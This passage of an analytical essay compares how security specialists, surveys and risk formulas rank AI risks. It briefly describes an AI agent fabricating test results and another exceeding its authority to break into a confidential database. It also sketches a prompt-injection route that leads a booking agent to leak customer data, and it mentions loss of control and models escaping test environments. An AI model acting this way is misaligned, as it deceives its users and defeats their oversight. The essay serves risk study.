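# How Security Specialists Rank AI Risks by Starting from the Adversary

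## How security specialists judge a risk

When specialists in computer security and national defense decide which dangers to an organization or country deserve attention first, they usually begin with the adversary, a person, group or state that may deliberately cause harm. They ask who the adversary is, what it wants, what it can do and which weaknesses it can reach. When they ask these questions about artificial intelligence, they tend to rank deliberate misuse, theft of AI models and cyberattacks near the top. The questions are harder to apply when nobody intends harm, for example when competition pushes companies to release systems they have barely tested.

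A hospital beside a river might have money this year for either a flood wall or protection against ransomware, malicious software that locks an organization's files until the victim pays. Engineers can use decades of river-level records to estimate how often water will reach the ground floor. A wall reduces the damage without changing the chance of high water. A ransomware gang, by contrast, can respond to what the hospital does. If the hospital buys better email filters, the gang may bribe an employee, wait for a holiday weekend or attack a clinic across town instead. If it attacks the clinic, the hospital is safer but the city is about as badly off as before.

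The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2012 as Special Publication 800-30, uses the term "threat shifting" for the way adversaries adapt to defenses. An adversary can change its timing, its target, the resources it commits or its method. Because adversaries can adapt, judging the risk of an attack requires different evidence from judging the risk of other events. The guide advises assessors to judge the likelihood of an attack from the adversary's intent, capability and targeting, and to judge the likelihood of other events from historical records and similar data.

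### The working vocabulary

Security analysts use "adversary" and "threat actor" interchangeably. Capability is the skill, money, people, tools and time that an adversary can bring to an attack. Intent is what it wants to achieve and how willing it is to act. An adversary can have much of one and little of the other. For example, a foreign intelligence service may be able to shut down a hospital but have no reason to, while a dismissed employee may want to but have only an old password. Writers on AI also use "capability" for what a model can do, and "model capability" is the clearer term for that meaning.

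A system's attack surface is every point where an adversary could enter it, influence it or extract something from it. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) maps the attack surface of a personal AI agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and send messages for its owner. In the paper's example, a developer who runs an online booking service alone lets the agent answer customer email. Anyone who emails customer support or publishes a web page the agent reads can then put text in front of the model. Instructions hidden in an email attachment could lead the agent to look up other customers' records and send them out.

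A threat model is a written account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and how they would proceed. For their threat model, Van hamme and colleagues kept only adversaries with a credible motive and a realistic way in, then compared each one's skill with the skill each route requires. The most realistic attacker was a malicious customer with little technical ability, because customers can legitimately reach the agent through the support inbox. Stealing customer records this way scored 9, the highest score on the scale. Cutting the agent's command tool off from the network did not lower the score, because the agent could still send email.

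Analysts also split a risk into threat (a source of harm), vulnerability (a weakness the threat can use) and consequence (the resulting damage). For the hospital, these might be the gang, an outdated server and a week of canceled operations. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, uses this split throughout and multiplies the three parts as a rule of thumb.

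The literature uses "threat" inconsistently. A Federation of American Scientists report breaks a threat down into intent and capability, and by that definition only an adversary can be one. Yet the same report uses polio as an example and says vaccination reduces the "effective threat", though a virus has no intent. NIST defines a threat more broadly, as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. An analyst who holds strictly to intent and capability has no intent to assess for a flood or for an AI system that fails on its own, and may leave both off the list.

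### Threat sources with and without an attacker

NIST sorts the sources of threats into four types. The hospital examples below are illustrations.

| Type of source | What it covers | Example in a hospital | What assessors rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | People, groups, organizations or states that seek to exploit an organization's dependence on computers | A ransomware gang locks the patient records | Capability, intent and targeting |
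| Accidental | Mistakes that people make in their everyday work | An administrator deletes a database | Range of effects |
| Structural | Failures of equipment, software, power or cooling, through age or overload for example | A cooling unit breaks and the servers shut down | Range of effects |
| Environmental | Natural disasters and outside infrastructure failures that the organization cannot control | The river floods the basement | Range of effects |

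Each rating has five levels, from very low to very high, with matching numbers from 0 to 100. The capability scale runs from an adversary with very limited expertise and resources to one that can sustain several coordinated attacks. The targeting scale runs from an adversary that may have no particular target in mind to one that studies a single organization, its key employees and its suppliers. The lowest level of the intent scale describes vandals who do not care whether anyone notices them. Concern about detection grows as the aims become more serious, then drops at the highest level, where the adversary wants to cripple or destroy a core function and cares about secrecy only as far as the plan needs it. Range of effects measures how much of the organization's computing an event would touch, from a few minor resources to almost everything. The numbers are less exact than they look, since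 the middle level alone covers 21 to 79.

Official security guidance has therefore covered risks without an attacker since at least 2012. It has three ratings for attackers but only one for other sources of risk, which measures how far the damage would spread. Assessors have to estimate the likelihood of these other risks mostly from past experience. That works for floods and failing disks, but a new kind of AI failure has little history. For an adversary who has never attacked, assessors can at least reason from motive and means.

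Van hamme and colleagues had to fill this gap when they applied the NIST categories to their booking agent. In one scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that omits the payment condition, so it cancels paid bookings too. Customers receive false cancellation notices, and the payment system attempts refunds. The team classified this as an accidental source, extending a category that NIST had written for human error. Instead of rating an attacker's capability, they estimated how likely the model was to make a mistake. The scenario scored 6, a high risk, and they concluded that accidental sources need the same rigor as adversarial ones wherever a system can act without human confirmation.

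That conclusion seems right, but the score behind it is less reliable. The method gives each scenario the worst damage rating from any source, and the team rated deliberate corruption of the database as high but accidental corruption as only moderate. With the moderate rating, the scenario would score 4. Even a careful assessment of a risk without an attacker can therefore be based partly on the damage an attacker could do.

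In the third row of the table, NIST uses "structural" for failures such as a dead disk, a broken air conditioner or software that crashes. But in debates about AI, the word comes from social science and refers to incentives, dependence and the distribution of power.

### Misuse, accident and structural harm

The social sense comes largely from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a fraudster imitates a relative's voice. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the tool or the machine that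 went wrong, when the causes often lie much further back.

One of their examples is the railways of 1914. On one interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization, which helped turn a crisis into the First World War. Historians still argue about how much this mattered, but the example works as an illustration because the trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them.

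Their other main case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. The accident therefore also had a structural cause. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

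Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the categories apart by asking whose behavior would have to change to prevent the harm. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or access to the tool, while preventing an accident means improving an engineer's competence or caution. When the cause is structural, replacing any one person leaves the risk about the same, because the next person faces the same incentives. Structural harm therefore has no single attacker or faulty part to blame. This makes it awkward for a method that starts by naming an adversary, because analysts have nobody whose capability or intent they could rate.

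Later writers divided the accident category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper about AI that could match people across most mental work, separates misalignment from ordinary mistakes. Misalignment broadly means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend, but Google DeepMind reserves the word for a system that knows it is acting against its developer's intent. A system that makes a mistake does not know that its output will cause harm, so the faulty booking command would count as one. Google DeepMind says that mistakes involve no adversary and that testing and other standard engineering can reduce the risk drastically. The contrast implies that a misaligned system is closer to an adversary, and the company's strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Google DeepMind considers structural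 risks a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own remedy. Its strategy does not aim to address them, though some of its technical work is relevant to them.

### Three ways of thinking about safety

These categories reflect different professional habits. The Federation of American Scientists, drawing on workshops with more than 300 participants, distinguishes three ways people think about AI, often without saying which one they hold. Accident-focused thinking is about breakdowns, brittle systems and failures that spread through complicated machinery. Adversarial thinking is about misuse, routes of attack and human threat actors. Misaligned-agent thinking is about loss of control, where people can no longer reliably stop or correct an AI system.

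Suppose an AI agent in the hospital deletes a ward's medication records. An engineer focused on accidents looks for the test that should have caught the fault. A security analyst wants to know who planted an instruction in the agent's inbox, and a researcher who worries about misaligned agents checks whether the deletion served a goal that nobody gave the system. All three would call their work safety, but they would choose different defenses. The Federation's list has no separate school for structural harm, although its report describes competition as wearing down caution.

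In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) distinguished the first two habits more sharply. Safety work protects the surroundings from the system, while security work protects the system from its surroundings, which are often hostile. She concluded that threat modeling is a poor tool for measuring harms that an AI system itself causes, and that threat models should be one part of a broader safety assessment. Her argument carries some weight because she published it at Trail of Bits, a security company. However, misuse doesn't fit her distinction well. A criminal who writes malware with a chatbot is an adversary, but he harms third parties rather than the chatbot.

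Other classifiers sort risks by intention instead. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written for AI auditors, puts attacks on AI and harmful uses of it in one category and unintentional failures in another, because threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines. This keeps misuse with the security specialists. Misalignment doesn't clearly fit either category, since no person intends the harm, yet it may look purposeful. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that misalignment departs from the usual threat models because the software itself is the adversary. The closest parallel they find in existing practice is the insider threat, an employee who already has access. How far that comparison holds depends on whether an AI system can count as an actor. If it cannot, as the Federation of American Scientists observes, worries about control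 look exaggerated, and if it can, a framework made for human misuse is incomplete.

### Who counts as a security practitioner

A security practitioner here means someone whose job is to anticipate and resist deliberate adversaries. This excludes most engineers who study accidents and most researchers who study misalignment, though some people do both kinds of work. Security practitioners fall into two groups with different concerns.

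Company security teams include chief information security officers, auditors and penetration testers, who break into systems with permission to find weak points. NIST wrote its guide for people in these roles, mainly in civilian federal agencies, and encouraged private companies to use it too. These teams have traditionally focused on harm to their own organization. Sinha and colleagues write that teams that stage practice attacks look mainly for economic and reputational damage, and that harms to society or to users' mental health usually fall outside their scope.

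Intelligence and defense analysts work for states. The Federation of American Scientists describes national security officials as concerned with military advantage and strategic stability, which roughly means that rival powers have little reason to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. The NIST guide does not automatically apply to their computer systems for intelligence, codebreaking, military command or weapons.

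A company's security chief and a defense analyst may agree on who stole an AI model and how the thief got in, but still rank the theft differently on their lists of risks. The thief takes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run it. The security chief considers the lost investment and the embarrassment, while the defense analyst asks which government now has the copy and what it can do that it couldn't do before.

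## What security leaders and mixed expert panels rank highest

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 partly support the claim that security specialists rank misuse, model theft and cyberattacks highest. Misuse and cyberattacks rank at or near the top in most of these surveys. Model theft rarely appears, mainly because most questionnaires did not list it. When respondents could also rate risks that involve no attacker, they often ranked those risks close behind attacks and sometimes ahead of them.

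### Company security chiefs

The largest survey, the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), covers 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries, including 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives. They answered between August 25 and October 1, 2025.

One question was "Which cyber risks concern you most for your organization?" The published ranking has seven entries: ransomware, fraud and phishing, supply chain disruption, exploitation of software flaws, insider threats, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic until it fails) and AI vulnerabilities. Security chiefs ranked ransomware first, supply chain disruption second and software flaws third, while chief executives ranked fraud first and AI vulnerabilities second. Eighty-seven percent of respondents thought AI vulnerabilities had grown as a risk over the past year,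 the highest share for any of the seven.

Another question asked respondents which of six security issues concerned them most about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Data leaks came first with 34%, ahead of attackers' growing abilities with 29% and the technical security of AI systems with 13%. A year earlier, attackers' abilities had led data leaks by 47% to 22%. Data leaks can happen without an attacker, for example when an employee pastes customer records into a chatbot.

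None of these lists included theft of a model's weights, help with building a biological weapon, loss of control over an AI system, or competition between AI companies. That is reasonable for a survey about corporate cybersecurity, but the results therefore cannot show whether security chiefs consider ransomware more dangerous than misalignment. In the same survey, 41% of respondents said their cyber risk strategy covers natural disasters, which involve no attacker, compared with 64% for politically motivated cyberattacks.

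### National security specialists

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked broader questions of 111 specialists between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the specialists, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

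Respondents chose the three greatest threats that advanced AI poses to US national security:

- 72% included misuse by adversaries.
- 51% included automated disinformation.
- 39% included security weaknesses in AI systems.
- 39% included people gradually ceding decisions to AI.

The first three usually involve an attacker. The fourth is closer to structural harm, because people could hand over decisions one at a time without anyone intending the result.

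Misuse has a clear lead here, but the same respondents also took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. Confidence that AI would stay under control was evidently not why respondents put misuse first. A top-three question measures priority, which can also depend on how soon a danger might arrive and whose job it is to deal with it.

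The answers also changed with the subject. Across the whole sample, the top military risk was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could manage. A group of 42 specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons then each picked three risks to nuclear weapon systems. Of these specialists, 62% chose wrong or ambiguous advice from AI, and the same share chose automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, when time is short. These are failures inside a country's own command system that can happen without an enemy causing them.

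The cybersecurity specialists, also 42 people, worried most about attacks. Of this group, 52% rated AI's ability to find software flaws and develop ways to exploit them as a critical risk, compared with 35% for AI-assisted social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving them access. The nuclear group also works in security but worried most about error, so a security background alone does not seem to determine the ranking.

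The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that experts in the survey expected basic security failures to be the main cause of both stolen model weights and loss of control. The experts might have answered differently a few weeks later, because the survey closed shortly before several organizations disclosed that AI models had broken out of test environments and acted against real systems.

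The US intelligence agencies publish their view each year in the Annual Threat Assessment, which is an official document rather than a survey and so has no sample or vote count. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the latest edition on March 18, 2026. The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report* states that the agencies call AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and warn that adversaries are using it to increase their military power, cyber capabilities and global influence. The agencies identify China as the leading competitor (Kozlowskyj, 2026, *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*).

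This account of AI centers on adversaries, as one would expect from agencies that watch foreign powers. The time frame also favors such threats. Liberty Nation News quotes the introduction as limiting the assessment to serious threats "primarily during the next year", which largely excludes harms that build up slowly. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points out that the agencies left out disinformation. But half of the specialists whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed put it among their top three threats.

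### The 272-expert Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited a mixed panel of 272 experts from 37 countries to assess a much longer list, covering 24 kinds of AI risk. The team was led from the MIT FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's ratings and reasons from each round. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

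For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organizations add no new protections against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five remained above 10% and none fell below 5%. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy, so a wave of fraud could qualify without killing anyone if the losses were large enough.

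The table shows five risks that matter most for comparing attacks with other dangers.

| Risk | Where the harm comes from | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | Attackers, misaligned systems or malfunctions | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Attackers | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | Structural | 18.0% | 11% |
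| Misalignment | The AI system itself | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | Structural | 16.6% | 7% |

Weapons and cyberattacks rank near the top, but their lead over the structural risks is small. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.0% to 21.6% for competition, so another panel could easily rank them in a different order. The two tied at 3.49 out of 5 on average severity, which takes all five levels of harm into account. Fraud and scams also involve an attacker but were not among the five most severe risks.

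The 24 categories do not include model theft. The closest category, security weaknesses in AI systems, also covers data breaches and manipulated outputs, so experts who were very worried about stolen weights could not report that concern separately.

Saeri and colleagues do not split their results by profession. Among the experts who gave an employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and 9 at leading AI companies, but no category identifies security specialists. The study therefore shows how a broad group of AI risk experts ranks attacks, but not whether the security specialists among them ranked attacks higher than the other experts did.

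The risks are also hard to compare because experts estimated severity only for those they claimed to know about. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 125 in misalignment and 68 in competition. Each score may therefore partly reflect how worried the specialists in that subject are. The researchers also suspect that people can picture a security disaster more easily than gradual social change, which could raise the scores for attacks.

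One question avoids the problem of separate groups, because every expert could choose up to three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and deliberate disinformation and surveillance with 22.1%. Misuse led by much more among US national security specialists, with 72%. Part of the difference probably comes from the longer list, which splits the votes for misuse among three risks.

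### The Australian stress test

The AI Legislation Stress Test, which the Australian charity Good Ancestors published in August 2025, offers a more direct comparison because it used the same two scales for threats with and without an attacker. *Horizon 2* (2025), a Good Ancestors submission to the Australian government, describes the 64 participants as experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law.

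The charity borrowed its method from the UK government's national risk assessment. Experts first estimated how likely each threat was to cause at least moderate harm (more than nine deaths or more than A$20 million in economic costs) in Australia within five years. They then judged how bad the harm would be if it happened. Neither step required them to identify an adversary or rate its intent.

Two of the five threats come from people misusing AI. Someone might strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or use a model to learn how to carry out an advanced cyberattack or build a weapon. The other three come from AI systems themselves. An unreliable agent tries to do what its user wants but fails, for example by inventing the results of a security test it never ran. An unauthorized agent is competent but exceeds its authority, such as by breaking into a confidential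 database when its user only asked for market research. The last threat is that people lose control of an AI system, perhaps because it copies or improves itself.

The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article by the test's publishers, adds percentages for two of the threats.

| Threat | Attacker? | Likelihood of at least moderate harm | Harm if it happened |
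|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of open-weight models | Yes | Likely or probable | Less than catastrophic |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | Yes | 40–50% | 201–1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion a year |
| Unreliable agents | No | Likely or probable | Less than catastrophic |
| Unauthorized agent actions | No | Lower than "likely or probable" | Less than catastrophic |
| Loss of control | No | 10–20% | Catastrophic: over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion |

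UK analysts use "likely or probable" for a chance of roughly 55% to 75%. Unreliable agents therefore tied with open-weight misuse as the most likely risk. The experts considered loss of control much less likely but expected it to have the worst consequences. Their top priority overall was still access to dangerous capabilities, which involves an attacker and which they rated as both fairly likely and severely harmful.

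These results suggest that the scoring method strongly affects how risks rank. An unreliable agent has no intent to rate on the NIST scales, but it can score high under a method that needs only likelihood and consequence. Scores for threats without an attacker may still be inaccurate. The 10–20% chance of losing control rests on expert judgment, because there is no record of past cases from which to calculate it. Good Ancestors also gives a single median for the whole group, which hides any difference between the security specialists and everyone else.

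The publisher, Good Ancestors, has a stake in the results. It campaigns on AI policy and helps organize Australians for AI Safety, a campaign group that publicized the findings. The charity's submission uses the findings to argue for an Australian AI law and a national AI safety institute. The experts' answers supported that case, with between 78% and 93% of them, depending on the threat, considering existing government measures inadequate. This does not show that the scores are wrong, but the charity chose and defined the five threats, and those choices can affect the scores as much as the experts do.

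### How questions, volunteers and jobs affect the answers

The same people can rank risks differently depending on the question. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI ranked 20th out of 24 for severity but 8th when experts chose their top concerns. In the US survey, 87% of the national security specialists agreed that AI can work out sensitive information from public data, but only 6% put this among their top three threats.

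A survey's subject also affects which risks rank highest. Brandt and Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about who will have the most advanced AI by 2035 and how countries will govern it. The experts disagreed on most points but agreed that no one is prepared to govern the AI that could be coming. Because the questions were about power and institutions, cyberattacks were unlikely to emerge as the main concern.

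The studies define "catastrophe" differently. The threshold is just over 1,000 deaths in the Australian test, more than a million in the Delphi study and 10 million in the survey of US specialists. The same person could therefore give three very different probabilities for "an AI catastrophe" without contradicting themselves.

Respondents also choose whether to take part, and people who are worried about AI may be more willing to answer a long questionnaire about its risks. Saeri and colleagues could track responses for 826 people invited by email or through colleagues' recommendations, and only 20% of them completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves through a public form. The expert groups also overlap, so agreement between these studies is not fully independent confirmation. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, lead author of the US survey, and Greg Sadler, lead author of the Australian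 test, are both contributing authors on the Delphi study, and many of that study's authors served on its panel.

The World Economic Forum's results are the clearest sign that people's jobs affect their answers, because chief executives and security chiefs answered the same question about their own organizations. Chief executives ranked fraud first, while security chiefs ranked ransomware first. The Forum suggests that executives focus on preventing financial losses and security chiefs on keeping operations running. Security chiefs have to restore the computers after a ransomware attack, so they have good reason to rank it first, whatever they think about the long-term dangers of AI.

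The same explanation could apply to national security specialists, whose job is to watch foreign adversaries. To separate their beliefs from their duties, researchers would have to give security specialists and other experts the same list of risks, define levels of harm the same way, ask about danger to society as a whole, and report each profession's answers separately. None of these surveys did all four.

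## The Homeland Security risk formula and attackers who adapt

Survey answers depend partly on the respondent's job and on the wording of the question. A formula seems to reduce both problems, because analysts have to estimate each part of a risk separately and anyone can check their arithmetic. The best-known formula in US security work comes from the Department of Homeland Security:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

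Analysts multiply threat (the likelihood of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that an attempted attack succeeds) and consequence (the expected damage if it does). If there is a 20% chance that terrorists will attack a port this year, half of such attacks succeed, and a successful attack costs $100 million, the expected loss is $10 million.

### How the department arrived at the formula

The formula came out of a dispute over grants. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Department of Homeland Security’s Risk Assessment Methodology* (2007), reports that in fiscal year 2004 Wyoming received about $28 per resident from a homeland security grant program, while New York received about $4. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people found this hard to understand. In July 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks urged the government to distribute such money strictly according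 to risks and vulnerabilities.

Officials at first measured a place's risk by its population. For 2004 and 2005, they added together threat, critical infrastructure and population density. From fiscal year 2006, under Secretary Michael Chertoff, they multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence.

In practice, by fiscal year 2007 the department had in effect dropped vulnerability from the formula by setting it to one everywhere, because it had trouble distinguishing states and cities on this measure. A city that improved its security therefore kept the same rating. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, to examine these methods. The council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that most grant programs gave threat a weight of 20% and consequence 80%, and that population dominated the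 consequence score. The department was therefore roughly back to using population as a stand-in for risk. It had also counted only foreign terrorists and groups they inspired, so a domestic bomber would not have raised a city's threat score.

The National Research Council traces the method to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. For a flood, threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that flow, and consequence is the damage behind the levee. The council's committee judged the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be close to the state of the art, but it had much less confidence in the terrorism models.

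### The formula applied to AI

In its May 2026 report, the Federation of American Scientists argues that AI can affect all three terms at once. AI can increase the threat by making attackers more capable. It can add vulnerabilities as institutions come to depend on complex systems that nobody fully understands. It can also worsen the consequences by leaving people less time to respond.

A companion briefing, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, uses a cyberattack as an example. AI tools help attackers find targets and write code to break into them faster, so an attacker who already has a motive gains capability. The vulnerabilities are complex digital systems and employees who fall for deception tailored to them. The consequences can spread from one breach to connected systems such as power or water.

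The Federation of American Scientists does not calculate a score from any of this. It describes the formula as "a heuristic, and not a literal equation", and cites the National Research Council and the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox on its limits. It defends the formula as a guide to where governments can intervene. During the Cold War, for example, two measures addressed vulnerability and consequences without removing the threat. Hotlines between capitals lowered a vulnerability by making it less likely that one side would misread the other, and treaties that limited arsenals were meant to reduce the consequences of a war.

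This is a good defense of the formula as a checklist. A policymaker who has thought only about stopping attackers may notice that backups and emergency plans would also help. The National Research Council accepts the formula to that extent, calling its three terms a sound way to organize information about risk. But ranking risks also requires estimating how large each one is and how the risks change when someone acts on the ranking, and the formula does both badly when an attacker can think.

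### When the attacker changes targets

Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence works when the three are independent, as they are for a storm. But the National Research Council points out that terrorists prefer soft targets, so the threat to a place depends partly on how vulnerable it is. Lowering the vulnerability of one place may raise the threat to others, through what NIST calls threat shifting.

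Cox (2008) had already made this objection in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*. Cox also argued that analysts cannot simply add the scores of different targets, that the scores do not show how best to divide a defense budget, and that the numbers behind them are subjective and ambiguous.

A small example shows why the scores mislead a defender with a limited budget. Two hospitals each have a vulnerability of 0.5, and a successful attack on either would do 100 units of damage. A ransomware gang will attack one of them, the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The expected loss is 50 units. The defender can afford either to cut the first hospital's vulnerability to 0.1 or to cut both hospitals' to 0.3.

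| What happens | Loss at the first hospital | Loss at the second hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody improves security | 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 | 50 |
| First hospital hardened, gang's plans unchanged | 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 | 18 |
| First hospital hardened, gang moves to the second | 0 | 1 × 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 50 |
| First hospital hardened, gang gives up on it and does not move | 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 | 10 |
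| Both hospitals partly hardened, gang's plans unchanged | 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 | 30 |

An analyst who keeps the original attack probabilities will report that hardening the first hospital cuts the loss from 50 to 18. But if the gang switches to the second hospital, the loss stays at 50, and if only half of the 0.8 probability shifts there, the loss is 34. If the gang gives up instead, the analyst has understated the benefit. The National Research Council warns that analysts overstate the effectiveness of defenses when they ignore target switching and understate it when they ignore deterrence.

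The best use of the money changes too. With fixed probabilities, hardening one hospital appears to leave a loss of 18, compared with 30 for improving both. But a gang that always chooses the weaker hospital causes a loss of 50 if only one is hardened and 30 if both are improved, so the defender should split the money. Cox recommends models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then chooses the defense that leaves the smallest loss after that response.

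An attacker's response is hard to predict when the attacker can learn things the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine two attacks that would each kill a million people if they succeeded. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. The defender can either cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000 or cut the deaths from both to 200,000 each. Because B gives the attacker a better chance of success, an analyst using the ordinary method would recommend defending only against B.

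But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he uses B. Otherwise he tries A. Defending only against B now saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defense saves 576,000. The defender needs to know only that the attacker can do this research, not what he will find.

### When weakness and damage rise together

The second problem arises even if the attacker never changes targets. Suppose a hospital spends half the year in a bad state, with full wards and too few IT staff. During that half, its vulnerability is 0.9 and a successful attack does 100 units of damage. During the other half, its vulnerability is 0.1 and the damage is 10. An attack at a random time causes an expected loss of 90 in the bad half and 1 in the good half, for an average of 45.5.

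An analyst who estimates vulnerability and consequence separately will get averages of 0.5 and 55. Multiplying them gives 27.5, which is about 40% too low. The missing 18 is the covariance, which measures how much the two rise and fall together.

An error of this size can reverse a ranking. If another hospital is equally likely to be attacked, but its vulnerability is always 0.6 and its consequence is always 60, its expected loss is 36. Multiplying averages ranks it above the first hospital, when it should rank below. If the most valuable targets have the best protection, multiplying averages instead overstates the loss.

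Analysts can fix this part of the problem by multiplying within each state first and averaging afterward. The National Research Council agrees that estimates which account for such connections can still be multiplied in principle. But it does not think a simple product can represent feedback, where a choice that affects one term changes the others. For example, a patient gang would wait for the bad state, and the expected loss from its attack would be 90 rather than 45.5. Brown and Cox similarly point out that an attacker who waits for better odds succeeds more often, so the chance of success depends partly on the attacker's rule for when to act.

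AI probably makes such correlations more common. When a company gives an AI agent access to more of its systems, attackers may gain more ways to reach the agent and be able to do more once they control it. An assessor who rates vulnerability and consequence separately, then multiplies the averages, would understate the risk from the agents with the most access.

### What this means for AI rankings

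A risk score describes the risk before defenders respond to it. Suppose a ranking puts misuse of one company's chatbot at the top, and the company responds by blocking the dangerous requests. The score for that chatbot falls, but some of its users may switch to another model. The ranking was right about where the danger was, but it was a poor guide to how much the safeguards would reduce it. To estimate that reduction, analysts would have to assess the risk again with the safeguards in place, across all the models a determined user could reach.

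Publishing a ranking can also change which attack an adversary chooses. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who reads the defender's ranked list of five possible attacks. He avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. He chooses the middle one, so publishing the ranking makes it wrong. Another attacker, unsure of his own judgment, picks whichever attack the defender's analysts consider most likely to succeed. Their prediction then comes true, even if they chose it at random. Both cases are deliberately extreme. A national survey that lists "misuse" as a top concern gives an attacker little useful information, though a detailed public ranking of weak points would give him more.

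Here, modelling an attacker's choices improves on accident statistics. A hospital that has never been attacked may have excellent security, or gangs may have found easier victims nearby. Its record is the same in both cases, but in the second, an attack becomes much more likely once those easier victims improve their defenses. Defenders can also deter attackers by making it known that an attack would fail, but they can't prevent accidents such as disk failures this way.

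The models have serious limits. The National Research Council reported in 2010 that full game-theoretic methods, which calculate each side's best moves against the other, were not ready for problems of realistic complexity. It also thought terrorist groups were harder to predict than national armies, which train according to written doctrine. JASON, a defense advisory group, had gone further in 2009, concluding that nobody can validate predictive models of rare events that have never happened. That applies to the worst kinds of AI misuse, for which there is no record to test against. A model may correctly predict that an attacker will move to an easier target, but not how often.

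Precise numbers can hide this uncertainty. In one demonstration with invented data for downtown Chicago, department staff calculated that security improvements had reduced vulnerability by 31.06%. The National Research Council could not tell what this figure meant, and noted that if the underlying scores were accurate only to within 20%, the order of the "before" and "after" results could be reversed. Ezell and colleagues defend the formula more modestly, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk in a passage that Brown and Cox quote and dispute. This indicator is reasonable for separating very large risks from very small ones, but many of the AI risks that experts rank are much closer together.

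### When nobody intends harm

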